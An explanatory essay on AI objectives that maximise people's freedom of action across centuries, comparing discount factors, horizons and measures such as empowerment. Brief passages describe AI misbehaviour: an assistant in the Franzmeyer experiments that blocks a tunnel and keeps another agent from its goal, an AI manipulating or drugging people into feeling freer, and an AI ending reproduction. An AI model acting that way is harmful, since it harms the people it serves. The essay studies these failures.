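# How to value future generations' freedom of action in long-horizon AI objectives

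## What is an AI objective that maximises human freedom?

A freedom objective is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) to preserve or increase people's freedom of action. Freedom of action is the range of options a person has, meaning the things they can do or bring about if they choose to, and it is distinct from how satisfied they are. Most work on making AI useful starts from what people want, whereas a freedom objective starts from what they can do and lets them decide what they want. So far researchers have tried the idea on small problems: robots in simulated rooms, companions in video games, and an assistant for programmers. Some also propose it for far more capable systems whose decisions could affect people not yet born, but the idea is still incomplete for that use.

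In an AI that plans, an objective is a rule for scoring outcomes. The AI holds a world model, an internal representation of how actions lead to later states, where a state is a description of the whole situation at one moment. For each action open to it, the AI predicts the states that may follow, scores them, adds up the scores over time and favours the action with the highest expected total. The usual total is

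V = U(s₀) + γ·U(s₁) + γ²·U(s₂) + γ³·U(s₃) + …

U(s) is the score of state s, which in a freedom objective measures how free people are in that state. The small numbers count time steps. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a result once for each step into the future. At γ = 0.9, a result ten steps away has about a third of the weight of the same result now. The horizon is how far ahead the AI considers consequences. A programmer can set a hard cut-off by adding up only a fixed number of terms, or let the discount factor shrink the later terms until they no longer matter.

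### Why score freedom and not preferences

The obvious alternative is to let U(s) stand for how well a state suits people's preferences. The AI then has to estimate those preferences, usually from people's behaviour or ratings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways the estimate can go wrong: people act against their own goals, they may not know their goals, and their preferences change. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adds that different goals can produce the same behaviour, a problem that more data would not solve.

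An AI might be able to help people without knowing their goals by expanding their options, since options help with most goals. Health, money, knowledge and the ability to travel are useful to almost anyone. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of agents with very different final aims to pursue the same means. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) uses this idea to argue that an AI need not learn a detailed model of human values, since nearly all of them call for more power to act, and the values that do not are the most likely to drift anyway. A commenter replied that those drifting values decide whether the future is worth having. That seems right, so although convergence shows that people will want options, it doesn't show that they will want nothing else.

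A freedom objective still requires guesswork about people. Heitzig and Potham's AI doesn't estimate what anyone actually wants, but it needs a list of goals that people might have and a model of how they would behave if they had them. The advantage is that both can come from general knowledge, without data on each individual.

The case for a freedom objective is stronger for people who do not yet exist. We cannot observe their choices or ask them to rate anything, but we can predict a fair amount about the soil, water and institutions that will determine what they can do. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that the less confident an AI is in its estimate of someone's preferences, the more it should favour keeping that person's options open. Confidence is close to zero for distant generations, so for them this rule becomes almost a pure freedom objective.

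### How the idea developed

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster offered a personal maxim, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) later turned a similar idea into a quantity in *Empowerment*. They observed that sugar around a bacterium, social rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person each bring more possibilities of action. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much influence an agent's actions can have on later states of the world, as far as the agent can perceive the result. To compute it, one lets the agent take any sequence of n actions and looks at its sensors n steps later. The number n has no natural value, so someone has to choose it.

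Klyubin and colleagues wanted to explain how evolution might shape an organism's senses and limbs, so their work concerned the organism's own power. Wissner-Gross and Freer, who reached a similar principle from physics in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), also focused on a system's own options. They simulated systems pushed towards states from which many future paths remain open, and found that simple forms of tool use and cooperation appeared. In the best-known demonstration, which Hewitt described in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (2013), a pendulum on a sliding pivot swings up and stays balanced upside down, because more motions are available from there. Wissner-Gross later argued in *Engines of Freedom*, an essay for the website Edge, that AI designers should, for safety's sake, consider machines that maximise humanity's future freedom of action instead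 of their own.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, worked out that step for a single human and a robot. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars the human's way but cannot hurt the robot. A robot that maximises the human's empowerment blocks the beam with its body, but only when the human is close enough to walk through, and it avoids standing in the human's way, although nobody programmed it to do either. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this kind of help with help based on guessing the person's goal, and described cases where guessing fails because the goal is ambiguous or missing from the list of candidates.

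*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) then applied the principle to language models. It trained a coding assistant to write the predictable stretches of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The training used no human feedback. A second model estimated how predictable each continuation was, and the assistant learned from the longest one that stayed above a set likelihood. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred the assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. This is good evidence that the principle can produce a tool that is useful to one user over a few lines of code.

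Other proposed objectives cover whole populations. In *Freedom Is All We Need* (2023), Glisic suggested that a superintelligent AI should maximise the sum of how free all people feel, each scored from 0 to 1. This measures people's feelings rather than their options, and a reader objected that people asked how free they feel may report how satisfied they are. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead measured what people can achieve, and combined it across many humans and over time. They tested this with a robot in a small grid where one human was shut behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way without knowing where the human wanted to go. Their 2026 paper derives a similar objective from explicit axioms.

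### One river basin, three blanks

Suppose an AI runs the dams, canals and wells of a large river basin for the people who live there now and those who will live there in 300 years. It is instructed to maximise human freedom and can choose between two plans, Pump and Hold. Under Pump, it drains the deep groundwater to irrigate the valley. Each resident today has eight ways of making a living, but by year 300 the wells are dry, the fields are salty, and each resident has two. Under Hold, it pumps no faster than rain refills the ground, and each resident has four ways of making a living at both dates. How to count options is disputed, but suppose these counts are right, the population is the same at both dates, and the years in between can be ignored.

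The instruction does not settle which plan is better. Three things are missing from it.

One is the time horizon. If the AI looks only 50 years ahead, its calculation leaves out the salted fields and Pump wins by eight to four. Salge and Polani call the horizon "the central free parameter" of their method. Their example of what a short horizon misses is environmental policy, where lawmakers restrict freedom now to prevent damage later. Cannell recounts a toy-world experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an AI assistant tries to widen the choices of another agent, the leader, whose reward lies at the end of a narrow tunnel. The assistant steps aside if its horizon is long enough, but with a short horizon it blocks the tunnel and keeps the leader from the reward, because the tunnel offers few choices in the next few moves.

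The objective must also specify whose freedom counts, and a long horizon does not settle this. An AI that looks a thousand years ahead but counts only people alive today will choose Pump, because none of them will be in the basin in year 300. Counting more people raises other problems, such as whether to include towns downstream or people who will be born only if one of the plans goes ahead. Cannell concedes that an AI serving a narrow set of specific humans might seek to end reproduction. Glisic saw the opposite danger in a plain sum across people, which an AI could raise simply by making the population grow. Heitzig and Potham say in both papers that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause trouble at large scale, but they do not take the matter further.

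That leaves the weights. Suppose the AI looks far enough ahead and counts everyone at both dates equally. It still needs a rule for comparing a large gain to people who have many options with a small loss to people who have few. Three simple rules give three different verdicts:

| Score for each resident | Pump (8 now, 2 later) | Hold (4 now, 4 later) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of options | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Pump |
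| How many times the options double, starting from one | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Tie |
| Minus one divided by the number of options | −0.125 − 0.5 = −0.625 | −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5 | Hold |

The rule in the bottom row is a simplified form of the one Heitzig and Potham used in 2025. It includes inequality aversion, which gives a gain more weight the less its recipient has. They chose it so that no increase in one person's power could make up for taking away another's last choice between two things. Each of the three rules takes a position on what the present owes the future, or on what the well-placed owe the badly placed, so none is a technical default. People who value freedom equally could disagree about which is right.

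### An empty blank still holds a value

A programmer cannot avoid taking such positions by leaving them out of the objective. Leaving out the discount factor has the same effect as setting it to 1, so every year counts equally. Leaving out the weights means adding everyone's scores unweighted, so the century with the most people can dominate the total. If nobody lists the people to be counted, the AI will count whichever humans its world model happens to represent, and those will tend to be people about whom data exists.

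More often, the discount factor is carried over from another problem. In the experiment with the locked door, Heitzig and Potham set the discount factors to 0.99 "to promote farsighted behavior". That is farsighted for a robot crossing a small grid, where each step is a single move and the task takes few moves. In the river basin, where each step is a year, the same factor leaves year 300 with about 5% of its weight. The rule in the table's bottom row favoured Hold, but with this discounting Pump scores about −0.15 and Hold about −0.26, so the AI drains the groundwater. Hold wins only if the yearly factor is above roughly 0.998. If the AI plans in daily steps, a factor of 0.99 removes more than 97% of the weight of outcomes a year away.

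Heitzig and Potham (2026) treat the discount factors and aversion settings as value judgements, calling them "normative" parameters. Under their Impatience axiom, moving power from a later moment to an earlier one makes a history better, which rules out a discount factor of exactly 1. Economists would call this pure time preference, which means giving something less weight only because it comes later, apart from any doubt about whether it will come. This hardly matters between one robot move and the next, but in the basin it makes an option for someone born in 300 years worth less than the same option for someone alive today, solely because of the date.

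## How can freedom of action be measured across centuries?

The choice between Pump and Hold took the number of livelihoods in the river basin as given. Producing such a number requires deciding when two options are really different, and whether a good or reliable option counts for more than a poor or doubtful one. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several measures based on different answers to these questions. They designed these measures for people whose circumstances they could describe, so the measures are hard to apply to someone born in 300 years.

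### Counting options

Economists call the set of options open to a person a menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They started from three axioms, or basic requirements:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
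- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one from both, does not change how they compare.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three axioms is the one that counts the options. For example, a menu that contains only farming ties with one that contains only fishing, by the first axiom. If weaving is added to both, they still tie, by the third axiom. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same size tie, and the second axiom then puts larger menus above smaller ones.

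The obvious objection is that the rule counts trivial options as much as important ones, so a choice between two brands of salt adds as much as a choice between two careers. Pattanaik and Xu called the rule naive. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traced the problem to the first axiom, which treats being able only to beg as equal to being able only to farm good land. Weakening the other two axioms hardly helps, because the only new rankings it allows count options up to a ceiling. A ceiling could still matter in the basin. If options beyond the fourth added nothing, today's residents would be no freer under Pump than under Hold, and Pump would lose its only advantage.

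Foster partly defends counting options, arguing that it makes sense when we know nothing about them except that they differ. Once we know what a person prefers, ignoring it is hard to justify. We know much less about the preferences of people in year 300, so counting is easier to defend for them than for the living.

### Valuing flexibility

If a person's tastes were fixed and known, only the best option on the menu would matter. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, explained why people may still want the rest: they do not know what they will want later. He showed that people whose choices between menus meet some weak conditions behave as if they had a list of tastes they might turn out to have. They score a menu by asking how good its best option would be under each taste, and adding up the answers:

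value of a menu = p₁ × (best option under taste 1) + p₂ × (best option under taste 2) + …

The weights p can stand for how likely each taste is. Suppose a child in the basin is equally likely to grow up wanting to farm or to fish, and either life is worth 10 to someone who wants it and 2 to someone who doesn't. A menu with only farming is worth 6 on average, as is a menu with only fishing, but a menu with both is worth 10. Adding begging, which nobody wants, leaves the value at 10. This solves the problem of trivial options, provided the list of tastes is right.

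For living people, economists can infer the list of tastes from behaviour. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) showed how to do this from a person's choice of menu and their later choice from it. They also showed how to tell when a person has completely overlooked tastes that later turn up. Neither kind of choice can be observed for people in year 300, so the AI or its designers would have to supply the list, and nobody could check it against later choices until those people were born.

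One response is to weight every possible taste equally. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does something similar for AI agents, defining power as how well an agent could do on average across randomly drawn goals. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the better of two outcomes averages 2/3, the best of three 3/4 and the best of eight 8/9. This ranks menus in the same order as counting their options, but each extra option adds less than the one before. The result depends on every outcome's value being drawn in the same way. Turner and colleagues concede that almost any course of action could look useful for most goals if the spread of goals were sufficiently tailored.

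### Influence in bits

Empowerment doesn't require a list of tastes. Suppose an observer sees only the outcome of a person's action and tries to work out which action it was. The mutual information between action and outcome is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about the action, on average. It depends on how often the person takes each action, so the definition uses whichever mix of actions makes it largest:

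empowerment = maximum, over all mixes of actions, of the mutual information between action and outcome

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information that a noisy telephone line can carry. Eight buttons that each light their own lamp give 3 bits. If the lamps light at random whatever the person presses, the capacity is 0 bits. Two buttons that each light the right lamp nine times out of ten give about 0.53 bits.

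Channel capacity measures influence, which can exist without control. Suppose two buttons each light a different lamp, and someone has swapped their wires without the user knowing. The lamps still depend perfectly on the buttons, so the capacity is one bit, but the user gets the wrong lamp every time. For similar reasons, Heitzig and Potham object that the measure has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals.

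Over long periods, it also matters whose actions form the channel. The freedom of people in year 300 depends on the channel from their own actions to what happens next, while the channel from our actions to their world measures our power over them. An AI that mistakenly maximised our power over them could leave them very little freedom.

### The power to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham build their measure in two steps. First, they give a capability score, C, to each goal a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want.

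- If the goal already holds, C = 1.
- If the process has ended without the goal being met, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γₕ × (the average C one step later).

The factor γₕ, slightly below 1, lowers the score of goals that take longer. Apart from this factor, C is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried. Braham (2006), in *Measuring specific freedom*, earlier proposed such a "conditional probability of success" as the measure of a single freedom.

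Several axioms support the formula. C may depend only on what would probably happen if the person pursued the goal while everyone else behaved as predicted. It is zero exactly when the person cannot reach the goal. It equals 1 only when the goal already holds, because a goal can become pointless before it is reached. Other axioms make it possible to calculate C from the next state onwards. Together, the axioms still allow more than one formula, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

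The second step combines the scores for all the goals on the list into the person's individual power, I:

I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

The formula counts every goal on the list equally, so that the AI need not judge which goals are worthy. Goals that the person cannot reach add nothing. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be above 1, because a person who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. The logarithm makes power in separate areas of life add up. For example, four certain outcomes at work (2 bits) and two at home (1 bit) make eight combinations (3 bits).

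Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. I is log₂ k when a person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, and ζ = 2 makes it −log₂ k when chance alone picks among them. The table compares the measures when goals involve no delay and the list contains only the outcomes named.

| Situation | Number of outcomes | Empowerment | I with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight outcomes, each certain if chosen | 8 | 3 bits | log₂(8 × 1) = 3 bits |
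| Two outcomes, each certain if chosen | 2 | 1 bit | log₂(2 × 1) = 1 bit |
| Four goals, each attained half the time, otherwise nothing happens | 4 | 1 bit | log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits |
| Four outcomes, chance picks one whatever the person does | 4 | 0 bits | log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits |

In the third row, a person with four goals, each with a 50% chance, scores the same as someone with a single certain outcome and no choice. Squaring makes a goal with a 50% chance worth a quarter of a certain one, and a goal with a 10% chance worth a hundredth. Someone with a hundred ambitions, each with a 10% chance, would therefore also score 0 bits, though many people would call that person free. This is a serious drawback of ζ = 2 for an objective meant to cover centuries, because an AI that followed it would favour a safe, predictable society over one where people attempt difficult things.

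### A list of goals written today

An AI that plans for year 300 has to use a list of goals made today. A list written for the basin in 1700 might have included milling grain and floating timber downstream, but not generating electricity or cooling a data centre. A goal missing from the list adds nothing to I, even if people can reach it, so the AI has no incentive to keep it open. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the list from what large language models have learned about human goals. That list would be long, but it would still be based on what people have written so far. They also describe treating every state in the world model as a possible goal, which removes the need for a separate list but still leaves out any state the model cannot represent.

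Measuring options in bits cancels out some of this ignorance. Suppose inventions that nobody can foresee triple the number of livelihoods in year 300 under both Pump and Hold. Tripling adds the same number of bits to each plan, so the two still tie. With plain counting, Pump now scores 8 + 6 = 14 and Hold 4 + 12 = 16, so the higher-scoring plan switches from Pump to Hold. Under the rule that scored each resident at minus one divided by their number of options, it switches from Hold to Pump.

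A sum of bits therefore has an advantage over long periods, since errors that affect both plans in the same proportion cancel out. Heitzig and Potham's full objective loses this advantage because it transforms the bits again to express aversion to inequality, and so behaves more like the third rule. The errors also may not be proportional, because a dry, salty valley could prevent many of the inventions.

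### When are two options different?

Whether a change adds options depends on how one divides them. Cutting an apple into eight slices gives a person more things to pick up, but removes the choice between a whole apple and a sliced one. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) gives the example of two wine cellars, which offer more freedom than two bottles of wine even though there are two items in each case. Schmidt argues that people who value freedom should also value it for later generations, and assumes for this argument that there is some consistent way of dividing options.

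The philosopher Ian Carter, whom Schmidt cites, proposes distinguishing options by the regions of space and time that a person's body can occupy. Bodies and places will still exist in 300 years, so this rule is unusually stable. But it would barely distinguish between reading one book and reading another in the same chair, and more and more of what people do involves little movement.

The score depends heavily on how finely outcomes are divided. A person who could attain any of eight livelihoods with certainty has a score of 3 bits. If the AI's world model splits one of those livelihoods into a thousand varieties, the score rises to about 10 bits, though nothing in the person's life has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many listed variations distort the measure. They also warn that the choice of goals and the level of detail in the world model could produce "convenient"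 but inaccurate results.

Across centuries, the distortion would probably make plain counting favour the present, even if the designers had set out to treat all dates equally. Present-day livelihoods appear in job statistics and millions of documents, so a model built from such data will divide them finely, but it may represent the livelihoods of year 300 only as "agriculture" or "services". Splitting every option at both dates by the same factor would not harm any of the three rules, but nobody knows how to divide the options equally finely for a world that does not exist yet.

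### What people know and can handle

An option may be of little use to someone who doesn't know about it or who easily makes mistakes. Empowerment leaves this out because it assumes the best possible mix of actions, but C accounts for it by starting from a prediction of what the person would actually do. If nobody in year 300 remembers how to open an old dam's sluices, C for irrigating the fields is low, and teaching people how to open them raises it without any change to the dam.

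Having more actions to choose from can lower I for the same reason. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the action that serves their goal as any particular wrong one. With eight actions, each leading to a different result, their power is about 2.1 bits. It peaks at about 2.4 bits with 19 actions and falls to 1.5 bits with 100, because the many small chances of error add up. Empowerment would keep rising, reaching 6.6 bits with 100 actions. Heitzig and Potham prove that a planner using their measure would aim for the peak, and present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people.

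Limiting options to those a person can handle is sensible for an assistant designing a menu for a user it can observe. For people far in the future, the AI would have to guess how well they will choose, and they may have much better education and tools. If it assumed today's limits, it might try to protect them by closing off options they could easily have handled. Opening too many options would be the safer mistake, since people can ignore options or build tools to sort them.

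### Asking people how free they feel

*Freedom Is All We Need* proposes asking everyone from time to time, "How free do you feel?", on a scale of 1 to 10, instead of using lists or formulas. Glisic, the author, argues that people feel unfree when something stops them from doing what is both possible and desirable to them. Being unable to levitate doesn't make most people feel restricted, because levitating is impossible, and neither does the law against robbing a neighbour, because they don't want to do it. So the answers automatically leave out trivial options, and each person decides what matters.

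Unborn people cannot answer a survey, so an AI would have to predict their answers, and the predictions could be high for bad reasons. Someone who grows up in a salt-covered valley may regard farming there as impossible and report no loss. The measures C and I would still register the loss, as long as farming was on the list of goals. Glisic also worries that an AI might persuade or drug people into feeling freer. With people not yet born, it could do this without drugs by influencing what they grow up expecting. The survey is more useful as a check once they exist. If the AI reports that a generation has many bits of power but its members say they feel trapped, something is probably wrong with the list of goals or the model of how people behave.

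### Comparisons that survive a change of measure

Since no measure is clearly right, it helps to know which conclusions hold whichever measure we use. Foster offers a way to find them. One menu has at least as much "effective freedom" as another if, for every taste the person might turn out to have, it contains an option at least as good as anything on the other menu. If any taste is possible, this holds only when the first menu contains everything on the second.

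Suppose the two livelihoods left in year 300 under Pump are among the four left under Hold. Hold then gives the people of year 300 more freedom by counting and at least as much by Kreps's method. Their empowerment is also at least as high under Hold if the shared options still work the same way. The measure I is at least as high too, as long as the extra choices don't cause too many mistakes. Dividing the options more finely cannot reverse the result, because it divides the shared options under both Pump and Hold. By the same reasoning, Pump gives people today more freedom if its eight livelihoods include Hold's four.

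Comparisons of this kind fail easily. For example, if Pump's farm profits pay for a city that would not otherwise exist, people in year 300 have something under Pump that they would not have under Hold. Foster calls the incompleteness of this approach "severe", though he also calls the arbitrariness of counting "profound".

With modest assumptions about later tastes, it can compare more menus. In an example that Foster adapts from the economist Amartya Sen, everyone agrees on which options are great and which are awful, but on nothing else. Any menu with at least one great option then ranks above any menu without one. It seems safe enough to assume that people in year 300 will prefer clean water to poisoned water. Each such assumption brings back some of the guesswork about preferences that a freedom objective was meant to avoid, but this one requires very little.

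Variety can also help when tastes conflict. Foster describes a filmgoer who sometimes wants dancing without fights and sometimes fights without dancing. Her two moods rank four films in opposite orders, but in either mood she is better off choosing between the most dance-heavy film and the most fight-heavy one than between the two in the middle. An AI that doesn't know what later people will want could similarly keep very different ways of life possible instead of many similar ones.

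Comparing one century with another is much harder than comparing two plans for the same century. Today's menu and the menu of year 300 will each contain options missing from the other, so a claim that later people will be "two bits freer" than us depends on the measure. The sizes of gains and losses, which the basin decision requires us to compare, also depend on the measure. Moving from four livelihoods to eight today is a gain of four options, or 1 bit, or about 0.09 on the scale of Turner and colleagues. Moving from four to two in year 300 is a loss of two options, or 1 bit, or about 0.13. Adding the gain and the loss favours Pump if we count options, neither plan if we use bits, and Hold if we use the scale of Turner and colleagues. The measures disagree even before anyone has decided how much a later generation should count.

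## How far ahead should the objective look?

Measures such as empowerment and individual power (I) rate how free a person is at one moment. To compare plans such as Pump and Hold, an AI has to combine the ratings from many moments into one total, and its horizon determines how much each moment contributes. The horizon can change which plan scores highest, and some ways of setting it can also make an AI abandon plans it made earlier.

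### Windows, deadlines, discounts and averages

A rolling window counts the next H steps equally and leaves out everything after them. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead in this way. The window moves forward as time passes, so an AI with a 50-year window looks as far as year 50 at the start and as far as year 60 ten years later.

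An AI with a fixed deadline in year 300 looks 300 years ahead at the start but only one year ahead in year 299. By then it could drain every well in the basin while barely lowering its score, because the score does not include the people of year 301.

A constant discount factor γ has no cut-off, but it can still change which position counts as freer. Turner and colleagues compare a position that immediately offers two permanent outcomes with one that offers three after a one-step wait. By their measure, the position with three outcomes gives more power only if γ is above 2/3.

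Without discounting, the total score over an endless future is usually infinite, so the AI cannot use it to rank plans. It could instead compare their long-run average score per step, which is also the ranking that discounting approaches as γ gets close to 1. But a long-run average ignores any finite stretch of time. A plan that gave everyone in the basin only one livelihood for 1,000 years and five from then on would beat Hold, which gives them four throughout.

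A less extreme option is to choose a γ so close to 1 that raising it further would not change the best plan. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a γ exists for any given set of scores when the number of states is finite. But how high γ must be depends on the scores, and Turner and colleagues show that in some environments no single γ below 1 is high enough for every possible set. They also found that extending the n in empowerment indefinitely doesn't always work, because in some simple environments the result keeps changing as n switches between odd and even.

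### The effective horizon

A discount factor has no sharp edge, but the total weight it gives to all steps can be compared with the length of a window. Call the total S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so S = 1 + γS, which gives

S = 1/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, S is 100, so all future steps together weigh as much as 100 steps at full weight. The AI therefore has an effective horizon of 100 steps, though about 37% of the total weight falls on steps after the 100th.

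| Discount factor per year | Effective horizon | Weight of year 100 | Weight of year 300 | Weight of year 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 years | 0.00003 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 years | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 years | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Discount factors that look almost the same can give very different weights to years centuries away. Raising the annual factor from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight of year 500 by about 90.

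These horizons also depend on the length of a step. If an AI plans minute by minute, a discount factor of 0.99 gives it an effective horizon of 100 minutes, and a result one day away has about half a millionth of its full weight. To match a factor of 0.99 per year, the factor per minute would have to be about 0.99999998.

### Two discount factors in one objective

Heitzig and Potham use two discount factors that are easy to confuse. The first, γₕ, is part of the capability score C and concerns how far ahead a person's own goals reach. The second, γᵣ, applies to the robot (their term for the AI) and gives less weight to people's power at later moments.

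Suppose a resident of the basin can plant an oak wood that is certain to be ready for felling in 40 years. If γₕ is 0.99 a year, C for this goal is 0.67, and squaring it (ζ = 2) gives 0.45. If γₕ is 0.9, C is about 0.015, and squaring it gives 0.0002. The AI would then lose almost nothing by making the oak wood impossible. A high γᵣ would not change this, because it would only lead the AI to protect, over centuries, people's ability to do things quickly.

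One of Heitzig and Potham's examples shows the opposite case. A robot with γᵣ = 0 considers only a person's power at the present moment, and must decide how often to ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. The person makes a mistake 10% of the time. The robot asks for one confirmation when γₕ is 0.99, but their formula gives two when γₕ is 0.999, because the person loses less by waiting. So γₕ affects the robot's behaviour even when the robot gives no weight to later power.

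A high γₕ cannot replace a high γᵣ, though. If the list of goals includes conditions in year 300, a high γₕ makes the power of people alive today depend partly on whether they can bring those conditions about. This counts our power over the people of year 300 but leaves out their own freedom.

### An assistant that blocked the way

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) shows what can go wrong in experiments with a similar pair of settings. The researchers trained an assistant to give another agent, the leader, more choices on a small grid. The leader first learned to walk to an apple. The researchers then fixed the leader's behaviour and trained the assistant without specifying that the apple was the leader's goal.

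At each moment, the assistant's score was the number of positions the leader could reach within n moves. The assistant added up these scores over time with a discount factor, γₐ. Here n sets how far the leader's options reach, much as γₕ does, and γₐ sets how far ahead the assistant looks, as γᵣ does. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried n = 1, 3 and 12 with γₐ = 0.1 and 0.7. On a grid this small, 12 moves are effectively unlimited. They ran each combination ten times and got the same outcome every time.

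In one layout, a door between the leader and the apple stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. With a larger n and the higher γₐ, the assistant went to the switch and stayed there. With a small n and the lower γₐ, the assistant did nothing useful, and the leader never reached the apple.

The other layout was the tunnel from the earlier example, a dead-end corridor with the apple at its end and the door always open. With the higher γₐ, the assistant kept out of the way when n was longer, but when n was short it stood permanently in the entrance, because a leader inside would have few moves. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* attributes this failure to a short planning horizon, but it came from combining a short view of the leader's options (n) with a longer view of the future (γₐ).

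Lengthening the horizon doesn't help with every measure. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' earlier method, AvE, with every n from 1 to 12. It opened the door only when n was between 2 and 5, and left the corridor clear only when n was 1 or 2, so only n = 2 worked in both layouts. Franzmeyer's team suspects that AvE's estimate of the leader's empowerment partly includes the assistant's own.

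A short n is not always harmful either. In a foraging game and a game of tag, the researchers used n = 1 because a longer n took too much computation. The assistant did about as well in foraging as one trained directly on the leader's reward, and better in tag. Having more moves available right away went along with success in those games, but in the basin it often would not. A long apprenticeship or a decade of resting fields reduces people's choices before it adds to them, and an AI that counted only near-term options might prevent both. The grids were tiny, so we can't tell from the experiments how often this would happen in practice.

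### Where does a factor below 1 come from?

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham adopted a discounted total "for tractability". In their 2026 paper, they derive γᵣ from axioms for ranking histories (sequences of power levels over time).

One axiom, prefix independence, requires that adding the same first moment to two histories does not change which ranks higher. Together with some basic axioms, this makes each step's weight a constant multiple, γᵣ, of the weight of the step before. The multiple could still be below 1, exactly 1 or above 1. The Impatience axiom rules out the last two. Suppose two histories differ only in the order of a low power level x and a high one y, and f is the score of a level. Having y first must be better:

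f(y) + γᵣ·f(x) > f(x) + γᵣ·f(y)

Rearranging gives (1 − γᵣ)·(f(y) − f(x)) > 0. Since f(y) is larger than f(x), γᵣ must be below 1.

So the axiom assumes what the derivation concludes, and Heitzig and Potham do not argue for it. They describe most of their axioms about time as standard. They do justify discounting a person's goals, because goals can become irrelevant, but this supports γₕ and not γᵣ. The mathematics doesn't require impatience either, because they assume a process that eventually ends, so even an undiscounted total is finite. A designer who thinks that lateness alone should not reduce the value of freedom could drop the axiom and set γᵣ to 1.

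Heitzig and Potham suggest that the logarithms in their objective also discourage disempowerment in the far future, because a delay lowers every action's score by the same amount. This holds if the delay affects every goal alike, but the logarithms do not cancel the discounting by γᵣ. Suppose the basin has one resident at a time, with four certain options every year, and an action would permanently reduce these to one. With γᵣ at 0.99 a year and the aversion settings at 1, the action lowers the score by 2 bits if the loss begins at once, but by only 0.2 bits if it begins in 300 years.

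### The chance that nobody survives

A better reason for a discount factor below 1 is that there may be nobody left to benefit. If people in the basin have a 1% chance of dying out each year, the chance that anyone is there in year t is 0.99^t, which is the weight that γ = 0.99 gives. The weight falls only because people are less likely to exist in later years, so this isn't pure time preference.

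The argument limits how low the discount factor can go. Anyone who defends 0.99 a year on these grounds alone must believe people have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. At 0.999 the chance is about 10%. Glisic, in *Freedom Is All We Need*, expects a superintelligent AI to discount very little on these grounds, because asteroid strikes are rare and the AI could steer people away from nuclear war.

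Nobody knows the yearly risk, and this uncertainty raises the weight of the far future. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving to year 500 is the average of 0.007 and 0.61, or about 0.31. If the AI used the average risk of 0.55% instead, it would get 0.06. The results differ because almost all the chance of reaching year 500 comes from the case where the risk is low. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) describes the economist Martin Weitzman's general result that when the right constant discount rate is uncertain, the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate.

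If the risk could take any value, with higher values less likely, the weights can follow a hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average risk. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) attributes this result to Sozou (1998). With an average risk of 1% a year, year 500 has a weight of about 0.17, compared with 0.007 if the risk is known to be 1%. *Why wait?* (2026) places both cases in one family of curves, in which the hyperbola approaches constant discounting as the risk becomes more certain. It also shows that uncertainty about how fast rewards will grow instead reduces the weight of later rewards for anyone averse to risk.

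Instead of putting the risk in the discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter mention that one can leave the weights equal and represent the risk in the model of the environment. This seems better for a freedom objective. A risk built into γ is fixed, so the AI gains nothing by reducing the actual danger. If the world model includes a weak dam whose collapse could kill everyone in the valley, strengthening the dam raises the expected total. Including the same danger in both places would count it twice.

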